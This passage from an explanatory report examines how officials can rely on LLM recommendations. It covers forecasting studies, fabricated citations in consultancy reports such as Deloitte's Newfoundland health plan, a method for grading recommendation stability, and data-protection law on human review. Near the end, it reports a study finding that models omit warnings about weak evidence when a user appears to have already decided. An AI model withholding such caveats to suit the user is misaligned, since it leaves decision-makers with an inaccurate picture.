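This arrangement needs a decent estimate of p, and how well LLMs have forecast depends heavily on how people use them. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, gave an LLM eight weeks of COVID-19 hospitalisation figures for each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and asked for the next week's. They compared its forecasts with those from simple statistical methods and from a hybrid, in which the LLM predicted related figures, such as intensive care beds, and a statistical model did the rest of the forecasting.

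| Method | Average error, counties with few patients | Middle group | Counties with many patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest figure | 23.8% | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| Exponential smoothing (extends the recent trend) | 26.5% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| LLM asked directly | 25.4% | 22.6% | 19.6% |
| Hybrid | 31.2% | 24.9% | 18.8% |

Makkuni and Joshi conclude that LLMs are most useful when combined with a statistical model. Their hybrid beat the statistical model alone, but it did worse in every group than repeating the latest figure. The LLM on its own had one advantage over exponential smoothing. In the counties with many patients, it underestimated demand by only 1.7% on average, compared with 5.4% for smoothing, which matters to a hospital that might run out of beds. No method could consistently anticipate a change in direction, and the LLM's forecasts typically followed such changes about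 a week late. A governor who pastes recent figures into a chatbot may therefore get a sensible forecast in most weeks but a poor one when demand changes direction, which may be when she has to make a decision.

LLMs have done much better when they write the forecasting software than when they make the forecast themselves. In the United States, the benchmark is the ensemble, a forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) builds from many expert teams' models, and it is hard to beat. The CDC's flu ensemble ranked among the best forecasts every year, according to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system whose COVID-19 model had an average error score of 26 for the 2024–25 season, against 29 for the ensemble. The score rises when a forecast misses the true figure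 or gives too wide a range, so lower is better.

That test was retrospective, so developers could have favoured methods that suited a season whose results already existed. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues avoided this problem by forecasting in real time during the 2025–26 season. Their system used an LLM to write, test and improve forecasting programs for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The programs' combined forecast matched or surpassed the CDC's human-curated ones. This is strong evidence that an agency with few modellers could get expert-level forecasts for the coming weeks.

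LLMs can also help by simulating how people change their behaviour in an epidemic. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) tested this on the autumn 2020 COVID-19 wave. The average error score for hospitalisations was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for a version that assumed people's contacts would stay the same. These scores depend on the size of the figures, so they aren't comparable with Google's. The model received only information available at the time of each forecast, but an LLM trained later may have read about that wave. The model's remaining failures came mostly when the government tightened restrictions after the forecast date. Officials especially need to know about this weakness because they may be about to change the restrictions themselves.

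More autonomous systems are appearing too. *EpiGuard* (2026) reports an AI agent that beat the next-best methods by about 10% on Chinese data and 14% on American data. In one case study, it also predicted a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official outbreak notice. A single early warning is encouraging, but a health department would also need to know how often the agent raises false alarms.

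Human experts can still catch errors in a model's forecast. In the case study in *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), experts and a simple computational model predicted peak hospitalisations about equally well. The experts correctly dismissed some scenarios to which the model assigned a fairly high probability, such as a peak below 200. But they gave narrower ranges than the model, a sign of overconfidence. An epidemiologist reviewing a forecast may therefore be most useful for ruling out impossible scenarios, and should be more cautious about narrowing the model's range just because she feels sure.

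### What public health specialists hope for and fear

Few public health specialists seem to want AI to make policy. The UK Faculty of Public Health, which sets standards for the profession, surveyed 188 of its members between December 2024 and March 2025. Roy-Highley, Oskrochi and colleagues grouped the written answers by theme in *An opportunity to seize or a threat to mitigate?* Of the 145 members who described their hopes for AI, 58% mentioned automating routine tasks such as taking minutes and sorting email, 48% mentioned drafting reports and other documents, 40% mentioned analysing data, and only 6% mentioned guiding policy.

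Of the 152 respondents who described their concerns, 43% mentioned inaccurate or useless output, 41% bias, 18% over-reliance, 13% loss of skills and 5% job losses. People answered in their own words, so the other 82% may well worry about over-reliance too without having mentioned it. Respondents also chose to take part, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

Some of them feared that AI errors would enter surveillance dashboards and evidence summaries, and that other systems would then repeat them. The restaurant example shows why this fear is reasonable. It also shows that the routine tasks specialists most want to hand over aren't necessarily the safest. Writing emails and summarizing reports are both routine, but a summary that leaves out three cases of meningitis is much more likely to lead to a bad decision than a clumsy email.

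The survey suggests that agencies may have too few people who can judge a model's recommendations. Only 3% of respondents felt confident using the standard measures of a model's performance. Of the twelve who had some responsibility for decisions about AI in their organisation, only one was comfortable evaluating every aspect of a model that the survey listed, from its training to its safety. Roy-Highley and colleagues note that this skills gap may be easier to close than it looks, because epidemiologists already know much of the method under other names. For example, precision in computer science is the same measure as positive predictive value in screening tests.

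### When review is worth the time

Respondents disagreed about whether caution is the safe choice. One said that generative AI had no valuable uses for society. Another felt "a moral imperative to use AI" because it saves time. The second view deserves serious consideration in an outbreak, when people may die while officials check a recommendation.

US surveillance of respiratory disease runs one to two weeks behind events, according to Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026) in *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*. Models can make up some of this delay. *Large Language Models at Population Scale* cites a system that used social media to predict COVID-19 surges 7.6 days before official reports, and another that raised flu alerts in Wales weeks before people saw their doctors. Most such evaluations were retrospective, though, and if an agency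 raises a false alarm, fewer people may listen to its next warning.

The threshold example can show when checking is worth the delay. Suppose again that p is 0.2 and L is 10. Acting now costs 1. The governor could instead wait a day for a laboratory result that settles whether the outbreak is real. If it isn't, she pays nothing. If it is, she pays 1 to act and also suffers a share s of the loss, because she started late. The expected cost of waiting is

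0.2 × (1 + 10s)

This is below 1 as long as s is less than 0.4, so she should wait unless the delay lets through at least 40% of the preventable loss. If L is 100, the limit falls to 4%. There is therefore less time to check when an outbreak could be catastrophic, even though people usually cite high stakes as a reason to check more. The limits are lower for a review that is less conclusive than a laboratory test, and a review that couldn't change the decision isn't worth any delay.

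Officials can take some measures while experts review others. A health department can send out test kits and call in laboratory staff as soon as a model raises an alert, since these steps cost little and are easy to reverse. Epidemiologists can then review the case for closing schools while that work is under way. Three hours of review would add little to a surveillance delay of one or two weeks, and if a model gave warning several days earlier, there would be ample time for it. After a chemical leak, three hours could be too long, so the department would need to agree in advance which measures its staff can take immediately.

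## A health workforce plan with invented sources

Officials have more time to check the sources of a ten-year staffing plan than to check a recommendation during an outbreak, when they may have only hours. In March 2023 Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors, hired the consulting firm Deloitte to write its Health Human Resources Plan. The 526-page plan cost about 1.6 million Canadian dollars and cited research papers that don't exist.

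Newfoundland and Labrador published its health workforce plan on 29 May 2025 to guide hiring for the next decade. The plan has more than 100 recommendations and workforce projections for 21 occupations (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan*, 2025).

### How journalists found the invented papers

On 22 November 2025 The Independent, a local online news outlet, reported that at least four of the cited papers did not exist or appeared not to (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.*). Two of them supported claims about money. One was a study of a rural retention programme for nurses, which Deloitte cited when it wrote that recruitment and retention payments have "inherent cost savings benefits" because they cost less than recruiting and training new staff. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor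 named as an author of the study, told The Independent that her team had researched rural nursing but had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis, or even had the financial data for one.

Deloitte cited another paper for its claim that local recruitment is typically the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, who was listed as an author, said that the paper didn't exist and that she had worked with only three of the six listed co-authors.

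Deloitte cited the third paper to support a claim that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic. Its link led to an unrelated article on a journal's website, and the paper didn't appear there or in academic search engines. The journal's owner later confirmed that it had never published the paper, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. Deloitte used the fourth citation to support a claim about virtual care, such as video appointments.

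The reporter, Justin Brake, followed a link, searched for titles and contacted the people named on the papers. These checks required no knowledge of workforce planning.

### Who could have caught the errors

Deloitte had the best chance to catch the invented sources, because whoever added a citation could have looked up the paper first. The firm accepts full responsibility for the accuracy of its citations, but in its statements to the press it has not explained how it checked them before delivering the plan.

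The Department of Health and Community Services then accepted the plan and published it on its website. Its 2023 contract with Deloitte had no provisions on AI, according to CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026), and the published plan didn't disclose any use of AI. There is no public evidence that anyone in the department looked up the references before publication. After The Independent asked about them, the department told Deloitte to confirm they were accurate, so the firm was checking its own work.

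Krista Lynn Howell, then the health minister, and Pat Parfrey, chief executive of the provincial health authority, endorsed the plan when it came out. Howell could have asked who had checked the references, though nobody would expect a minister to look up every one in a 526-page plan herself.

Critics missed the errors too. On the day of the release, the nurses' union objected to outdated data and the leader of the New Democratic Party said the plan contained nothing new, according to the broadcaster VOCM. Soon afterwards, the health authority, NL Health Services, cited the plan in a status report on the Auditor General's recommendations. It listed a recommendation to develop nurse staffing plans as "fully implemented", partly because its own projections matched those in the Deloitte plan. The invented papers may have had no effect on those projections, but a reader of the status report would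 have had to go back through two documents to check.

### Why the plan looked sound

Before LLMs, people rarely wrote a convincing reference to a nonexistent paper unless they meant to. Most errors in references were wrong dates or misspelt names, so a complete reference gave reviewers fairly good evidence that the writer had found the paper. An LLM can write a complete reference without finding anything, by combining names, a title and a journal that plausibly belong together. It can invent a planning regulation in the same way.

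Some details in these citations are real, since MacLeod did study rural nurses and the respiratory therapy journal exists. A reviewer who knew the field might therefore have found the citations more convincing than a layperson would. The claims were also easy to believe, because few people would doubt that respiratory therapists had a hard time in the pandemic. A citation can also make people less critical, as it did with the doctors in the skin study by Chanda and colleagues.

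An official who acted on one of these claims would make an error of commission if the claim was wrong. Automation bias would not fully explain the error, because the officials had not been told that AI had supplied any of the citations. They were trusting Deloitte, and perhaps assuming that someone else had already checked. Automation bias better describes what may have happened inside Deloitte, where someone seems to have accepted an AI's citations even though a quick search would have cast doubt on them.

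### What checking would have cost

Suppose the plan has 400 references and checking whether each paper exists takes three minutes. One person could check them all in 20 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $2,000, or about an eighth of 1% of the price of the plan. A current LLM with web search could do most of this work, leaving a person to look into the papers it couldn't find.

A spot check would be much less reliable. If four of the 400 references were invented, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them. Since the full check takes so little effort, there is little reason to check only a sample.

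Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it takes longer. At half an hour each, 400 papers would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. This check will matter more as newer models invent fewer papers, because a model can still misdescribe a real one.

Checking the conclusion itself may take months. To find out whether local recruitment is cheapest, a department would need the costs of relocation, training and turnover for local and outside recruits over several years, and those records may not exist. MacLeod's team never had the data it would have needed to write the paper attributed to it.

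### Do the recommendations stand?

Deloitte said it "firmly stands behind the recommendations". According to the firm, staff used AI selectively "to support a small number of research citations" and did not use it to write the report. Deloitte promised to correct a few citations, which it said would not affect the findings, and had done so by March 2026.

Deloitte could be right about some of the claims. A conclusion can still be justified without one of its sources if other evidence supports it, and a real study of respiratory therapists' stress could probably replace the invented one without changing anything else in the plan.

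The claims about cost are harder to defend without evidence. Suppose the province pays 100 nurses $10,000 each to stay for another year, and replacing a nurse costs $50,000. The payments cost $1 million, so they save money only if they keep more than 20 nurses who would otherwise have left. If only ten of the 100 were planning to leave, the province would lose money even if all ten stayed. Any savings depend on how many nurses change their minds, so they are not "inherent", and the missing study should have measured that number. The payments might still be worthwhile on a ward that is dangerously short of staff.

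The health department offers a different defence, saying that the plan's long-term value lies in its forecasting model and that the false citations did not affect the model (Brake, 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). This is plausible, since a forecast of how many nurses will retire doesn't need a paper on recruitment costs. But a forecast that the province will be 400 nurses short doesn't show whether to offer bonuses, recruit locally or hire from abroad, and the invented papers supported claims about those choices.

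On the day the plan came out, Yvette Coffey, president of the Registered Nurses' Union, questioned whether its forecasts of improvement rested on 2022 numbers interpreted through assumptions from the 1990s. She may be wrong about the model, but correcting the citations would not answer her question.

To show that the recommendations still stand, Deloitte could publish the evidence that now supports each of the four claims and list the recommendations that depend on it. Adding new references to the old sentences would not be enough. The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report* quotes Chris Bruce, a resident who complained to the province's accounting regulator, calling it "a very backwards way to do research" to look for citations after reaching a conclusion. Deloitte's wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that it did this.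 If a claim came from the consultants' experience, they could have said so and let the department decide how much weight to give that experience.

### The nurses' union and the government

The nurses' union had wanted a workforce plan, and in 2023 Coffey said she hoped this one would prevent future crises (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded*, 2023). After the errors came out, CTV News reported, she said that qualified people needed to assess the information behind workforce decisions and that the money spent on the plan could have paid for 14 full-time nursing positions for a year. She was also concerned that the government was still using Deloitte, which it had chosen in June 2025 to carry out a review of core nurse staffing that it had promised the union (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Provincial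 Government Selects Preferred Proponent for Core Staffing Review*).

A new Progressive Conservative government had taken office in October 2025, so the ministers who had to respond had not published the plan. Two days after the story appeared, Premier Tony Wakeham asked a minister to review what guidelines would stop this from happening again. The province changed its contract templates on 2 December and its bidding forms on 15 January 2026, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Suppliers must now declare every intended use of AI, and the province can audit that use. But in March, The Independent was still waiting for an update on the minister's review.

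The new rules improve on a contract that didn't mention AI. But if nearly every consultant declares some use of AI, officials can't tell from the declaration which references to doubt. A department can also still publish a report without checking any of its references. Requiring suppliers to hand over a copy of each cited source, with the supporting passage marked, would help more. A supplier that has read its sources could do this with fairly little extra work.

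Efforts to hold Deloitte to account have had less success. The accounting regulator agreed to investigate Bruce's complaint, then told him in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. The province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is separate from the accounting firm Deloitte LLP and is not registered with the regulator. In March the health department said it was reviewing "options related to compensation".

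Brake also obtained internal emails showing that government staff had consulted Deloitte about the government's reply to The Independent's original questions. One email listed the firm among those who had approved a draft. The new health minister, Lela Evans, was uncomfortable with the proposed response and wrote her own. The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the citation review.

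Deloitte's Australian firm had faced similar criticism a month before the Newfoundland story, after a researcher found citations to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment in a report it wrote for the Australian government. The firm gave a partial refund and disclosed in a revised version that it had used generative AI, but said the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations (Paoli 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

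### The Education Accord and the American health report

Newfoundland and Labrador had an earlier warning. In August 2025 it published the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities that cost more than $755,000. The following month CBC/Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, found at least 15 citations in it to sources that don't exist. One was to a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. A university style guide uses the same citation as a made-up example of how to format a reference, according to a CBC excerpt on infoDOCKET (2025).

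The education minister at the time, Bernard Davis, insisted that AI had played no part. Paul Dinn, then in opposition, asked whether the government would only remove the citations or also check the parts of the report that relied on them (VOCM, 2025). The question mattered because some key statements rested on a single invented reference, according to James LeBlanc, a physicist at Memorial University who examined the document (The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*).

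Dinn later became education minister. In November 2025 his department described the false citations as "generated by AI" and said it had hired an outside firm to review every reference, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The government has not said who used the AI. The two professors who led the work say the errors must have appeared after they submitted their draft, and the department hinted at the same thing in its statement. If they are right, checking the draft could not have caught the errors, and someone needed to check the final version.

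The US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in May 2025, a week before the Newfoundland plan came out. The news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven of the cited studies did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one, said she had not written it. The *Washington Post* then found that some of the links contained a marker that OpenAI's tools add to references. The marker is strong evidence that someone used such a tool to find or format sources, but it doesn't show whether AI wrote any of the text. Neither the White House nor the health department confirmed that anyone had used AI. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the health department corrected the citations and said the substance of the report was unchanged.

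## A method for checking recommendations that have no correct answer

An official can't look up whether a new clinic should go beside the station or on a housing estate, as they could look up whether a cited paper exists. The council will build only one clinic, so it will never see how the other site would have worked. This means an LLM that recommends the station has no accuracy rate on choices like this, and officials can't use the weighting formula or the review condition to decide how far to rely on it.

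Ethiopia's Ministry of Health has this problem on a large scale. It is upgrading some health posts to offer services such as childbirth care, but it can't afford to upgrade them all. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with the ministry, for choosing which posts to upgrade. A program can count how many people each set of upgrades would serve. Experts also give advice in ordinary language, based on what they know about difficult terrain and local politics. Trabelsi and colleagues found no natural way to put coverage and advice on one scale, so their system guarantees a minimum level of coverage and lets an LLM adjust the plan to fit the advice. They also used an LLM to write the rules for scoring how well each plan followed the advice, so the evaluation also depended on a model's interpretation.

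### Varying the question

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes checking a recommendation that has no correct answer by varying the question and recording whether the recommendation changes. The paper uses "epistemic warrant" for the range of situations in which a recommendation is supported, and "reliance certificate" for the record of test results. The method works for choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

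The first test is to ask the model exactly the same question ten more times. If its answer changes, the recommendation is not firm, which may be reasonable when the options are nearly equal.

The next step is to reword the question without changing the decision. One version swaps the order of the options. Another asks which option is worse, so the answer should reverse. Others replace a word with a close synonym.

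The third test uses eight new, more specific versions of the question, such as one about engineering students. The last test uses eight versions about a wider or related group, such as all students or high-school students.

An official who asks a model the same question ten times could easily conclude that its recommendation is stable, even if describing the same odds differently would change it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. When they described the same odds as a chance of failure instead of a chance of success, the recommendation changed in 32% of cases. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating identical wording produced different answers 7% of the time, compared with 34% when the description changed.

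Each recommendation still needs testing even when a model's average score is good. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on questions with known answers. Rewording the questions barely changed overall accuracy, but individual answers often switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

### The four grades

Vardi and Sedoc turn the results into four grades.

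| Grade | Test results | What the official should do |
|---|---|---|
| No warrant | The answer changes when the question is repeated or reworded | Find out whether there is any basis for relying on the recommendation |
| Conditional warrant | The answer is stable so far, but changes in a narrower situation | Find out which narrower situation applies |
| Basic warrant | The answer changes only in a broader or related situation | Check that the decision won't extend beyond the original situation |
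| Strong warrant | The answer never changes | Rely on it more readily, allowing for the stakes |

A single changed answer is enough to fail a test. This is strict, because a model that chooses the station 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of choosing it ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰). The certificate also records the number of changes, so an official can distinguish one odd answer from an even split.

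The grades alone don't determine whether to act. Vardi and Sedoc point out that the same certificate might be enough for a cheap decision that is easy to reverse, but not for a costly or permanent one. For example, a council might need stronger support for a decision about where to build a clinic than for one about its opening hours, because the hours are easier to change later.

### An invented example

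Suppose a council has to reserve land for a clinic, either beside the station or on an estate across the railway. An LLM recommends the station site because people can reach it by bus and train from all over town.

The planning officer repeats the question ten times and gets the same answer. She then swaps the order of the sites, asks which would be worse, and replaces "clinic" with "health centre". The model's answers still favour the station.

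Next she adds local details, one at a time. The model still recommends the station when she says that parking is scarce or that many residents commute. It switches to the estate when she says that most of the older patients live there and that the only way across the railway is a footbridge with steps.

When she broadens the question to cover other public buildings and other towns, the model recommends the station again, but the grade stays conditional because of the footbridge.

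The officer can now ask local doctors where their older patients live, and walk to the bridge to see whether it has a lift. If it does, the reason for the switch no longer applies. If it doesn't, she has a strong reason to prefer the estate, although she may still decide that access for the rest of the town matters more.

A confidence score, like the signals shown to doctors in the Lahore trial, might have made her more careful without showing her what to check. The conditional grade identifies a fact that could change the decision, so she can spend her time on the bridge instead of on parking, which made no difference. It also helps with the hardest part of a justified override, which is thinking of the decisive fact.

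However, the automated version of the method would probably have missed the bridge. It narrows a question by replacing one term with a more specific one, so it might change "town" to "coastal town". Vardi and Sedoc suggest that organisations use specialist knowledge to write the variations and let decision-makers add their own. The officer would need to suspect that crossing the railway could matter, even if she didn't know that this bridge has steps.

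Eight variations can also miss an important condition by chance. If one in ten reasonable narrower situations would change the answer, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that eight chosen at random would include none of them. A strong grade therefore means only that none of the tested variations changed the answer.

### How well the grades worked

Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on seven models, using 100 choices covering 22 topics from real chatbot conversations. The choices were everyday and professional ones, such as whether hotels are nicer near an airport or in a resort. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, 25 were graded no warrant, 26 conditional, 13 basic and 36 strong. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got no warrant on 81, so its certificates would rarely help an official.

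Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the variations. Eighteen people examined a sample of 24 variations, and for 23 of the variations, a majority agreed that the type was as intended, such as a narrower version of the original.

A harder test used 40 choices whose grades people had set in advance. Subject experts wrote half of the choices and reviewed the rest. The method's grades rose in the expected order, with a statistically clear trend in five of six models. The exception, GPT-4.1 nano, was graded "no warrant" on 36 of the 40. Where the experts had named a better option, every recommendation graded above "no warrant" agreed with them. This is the most encouraging result, but it comes from only 30 choices.

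The exact grades were less reliable. They matched the intended grade in 30% to 60% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 24 matches out of 40. Its average scores imply that it matched all ten strong cases and seven to nine of the ten with no warrant. That leaves five to seven matches among the 20 conditional and basic cases, about as many as chance would give.

So the method was good at identifying the firmest and weakest recommendations but poor at grading those in between, including the conditional ones that should be most useful to an expert. Even if the grade is wrong, the officer can still use a switched answer by looking at the variation that caused the switch and judging whether it matters.

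Vardi and Sedoc also asked 63 people to make the original 100 choices, with about 21 answering each. People tended to agree more on choices where the model's recommendation had a higher grade. The correlation was statistically significant for six of the seven models, ranging from 0.37 to 0.59. Broadening the question added no clear information about human agreement beyond the other three tests, perhaps because few recommendations got a basic grade. A council short of time could reasonably skip that test unless it wants to reuse the recommendation elsewhere.

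The grades also provided information that the models' stated confidence did not. Two models stated 100% confidence in their answers on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their answers when the question was repeated and when it was reworded.

Agreement doesn't prove that people are right, though, so a grade that always matched public opinion would sometimes be a bad guide. People split roughly 64% to 36% on whether coal or solar power has a greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, although coal is clearly worse. In planning, nearly everyone on a street might agree that an addiction clinic should go somewhere else.

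### Consistent but wrong

A model can also give the same bad recommendation every time. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked models to distribute 1,000 lead-testing kits among neighbourhoods in each of three American cities. The models often overlooked places with high lead levels and many untested children, such as West Englewood in Chicago, and sent too many kits to lower-priority areas. They cited outdated data and gave more weight to stories about neighbourhoods than to the figures. Their average accuracy was 0.46, and the best result was 0.66.

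Afane and colleagues measured accuracy against their own priority score, but another agency might weigh the factors differently. A model that favours a neighbourhood because of its reputation may do so no matter how the official words the question, so its recommendation could still get a strong grade. A health department could test for this by replacing the neighbourhoods' names with letters and keeping the figures. If the recommendation changes, the names influenced it.

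Developers can also make a model more consistent without improving its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model by rewarding it for moral arguments that the model itself judged to be good. Afterwards, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict on difficult dilemmas in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it still sided with the person telling the story about as often as before.

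Consistency may be a poor way to choose between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models accepted their own earlier output when asked to check it. The more consistent models repeated more errors that doctors had confirmed, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam. This kind of consistency differs from stability under rewording, but the finding gives a council reason not to buy a model just because it earns the most strong grades. The pattern held only between models, so it doesn't show that a model's stable answers are worse than its unstable ones.

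Vardi and Sedoc accept that a "stubborn" model could earn a strong grade for everything. They suggest first testing candidate models on a varied set of decisions and looking for those that give nearly everything the same grade. This would expose general stubbornness but not a fixed prejudice about one neighbourhood.

Asking several models is a limited safeguard because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were especially likely to share errors, so better models may not solve this problem.

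### What counts as a reasonable variation

The grades depend on which variations count as reasonable, and Vardi and Sedoc give no precise rule for deciding this. If the officer asks about a station site contaminated with arsenic, almost any model will switch its recommendation to the estate, but the answer is useful only if contamination is a real possibility. No recommendation would get more than a conditional grade if the officer tried enough far-fetched variations, and nearly every stable one would look strong if the variations were all trivial, so a department that wanted a particular site could choose variations that favor it.

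It would help to write the list before seeing the recommendation and keep it on file. Objectors could then point out what was missing. Residents of the estate would probably think of the footbridge before the council did.

Another weakness is that the model writing the variations may miss the same local conditions as the model that made the recommendation. Vardi and Sedoc repeated the work with GPT-5.4 mini writing the variations under revised instructions, and the link with human agreement remained in all six models they tested. The general pattern therefore doesn't depend on a single writing model, but neither of the language models used had first-hand information about the place in question.

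The list can also include priorities. The officer could ask which site is better if the council puts older patients first, and which is better if it aims to serve as many patients as possible. If the answers differ, councillors should make the choice.

The official should also let the model say that it is uncertain. Vardi and Sedoc made models choose one of the two options, but in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 98% of the changes were into or out of "uncertain" rather than directly between yes and no. A forced choice could hide many of these changes. It also helped to state the chances of both success and failure in the question. Recommendations then changed in only 6.7% of cases, about as often as when the wording stayed the same.

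### When every version leaves out the same warning

A certificate records whether the choice changes, so it can't show that every answer omits the same warning. Suppose towns with clinics beside stations have fewer missed appointments, and the officer asks how to present this to councillors as a reason to choose the station site. Those towns may also be richer, which could explain the difference. If asking for a persuasive case makes the model less likely to mention this, rewording the request will probably produce the same omission.

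Okumura's June 2026 study of causal caution suggests that this is a real risk. Models in the study warned about weak evidence when asked to examine it, but rarely when asked for practical help. Okumura's explanation is that models trained to be helpful leave out such warnings when the user seems to have chosen a course of action, as in a request for help structuring an argument for using AI to cut staff.

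The experiment doesn't fully isolate that cause. Five of the six requests for practical help left out the data that the academic versions contained, so the models had less evidence to question. The sixth included the figure, a 40% reduction in report-writing time, and contained the question "How should we judge this?" The models stayed cautious in 34 of 40 answers to that request, but almost never in answers to the other five. Either the figure or the more open question could explain the difference. An official can easily use both by giving the model the data and asking how to judge it before asking for a recommendation.

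The officer can also add Okumura's follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships. The study didn't test sound evidence, so it can't show whether the request would produce the same doubts about it. If the model's output suggests that income differences between towns might explain the missed appointments, she still has to compare towns with similar incomes.

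## What the law requires of the person who decides

How much an official relies on a recommendation can determine which legal rules apply to the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only with the person's explicit consent, when they are necessary for a contract, or under a law that authorises them. Article 22 would apply if a health authority's software refused a patient a scarce drug and nobody looked at her file, but probably not if a doctor studied the file and agreed with the software.

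In between is the doctor who glances at the software's answer and signs.

### When a score counts as the decision

The leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave people scores that predicted whether they would repay a loan, and banks used the scores to decide whether to lend. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, depending on whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

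The judges noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. They also saw that counting only the bank's final step as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could then treat its score as merely preparation. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the restriction applies even if the person never objects.

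It is unclear what counts as "strongly", a question that Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises. The rate at which officials agree with a tool is poor evidence of deference, because an official who catches every error of an accurate tool still agrees with it nearly all the time. If a regulator treated high agreement as proof of deference, officials would have a reason to override good recommendations just to look independent.

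UK courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

### Meaningful human involvement

The UK has since rewritten its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act also made such decisions easier to justify. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. The four safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026, let people get information about the decision, respond to it, have a human intervene and contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

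The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on human involvement in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for a reviewer, who should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
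- take into account the relevant data and factors

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Checking a sample isn't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

If a council reviewed only one in twenty home extension applications, the other nineteen decisions would count as solely automated. Data protection law might still allow them with the four safeguards, but the rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data. A family asking for a ground-floor bedroom may explain that their child uses a wheelchair. To decide that application automatically using this information, the council would generally need either the family's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

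These rules may not cover planning, because they apply to significant decisions about a person, while planning permission is mainly about land and usually passes to the next owner. But refusing an extension affects what a family may legally build, and the ICO gives permits as an example of a legal effect. A council that wants to be safe can apply the criteria anyway, since they add little work to a proper review.

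The guidance may also change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code on AI will follow, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026).

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

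Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when it gives recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

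Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in Lahore did much worse when given wrong recommendations, despite their training. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act in most cases requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for recommendations in general.

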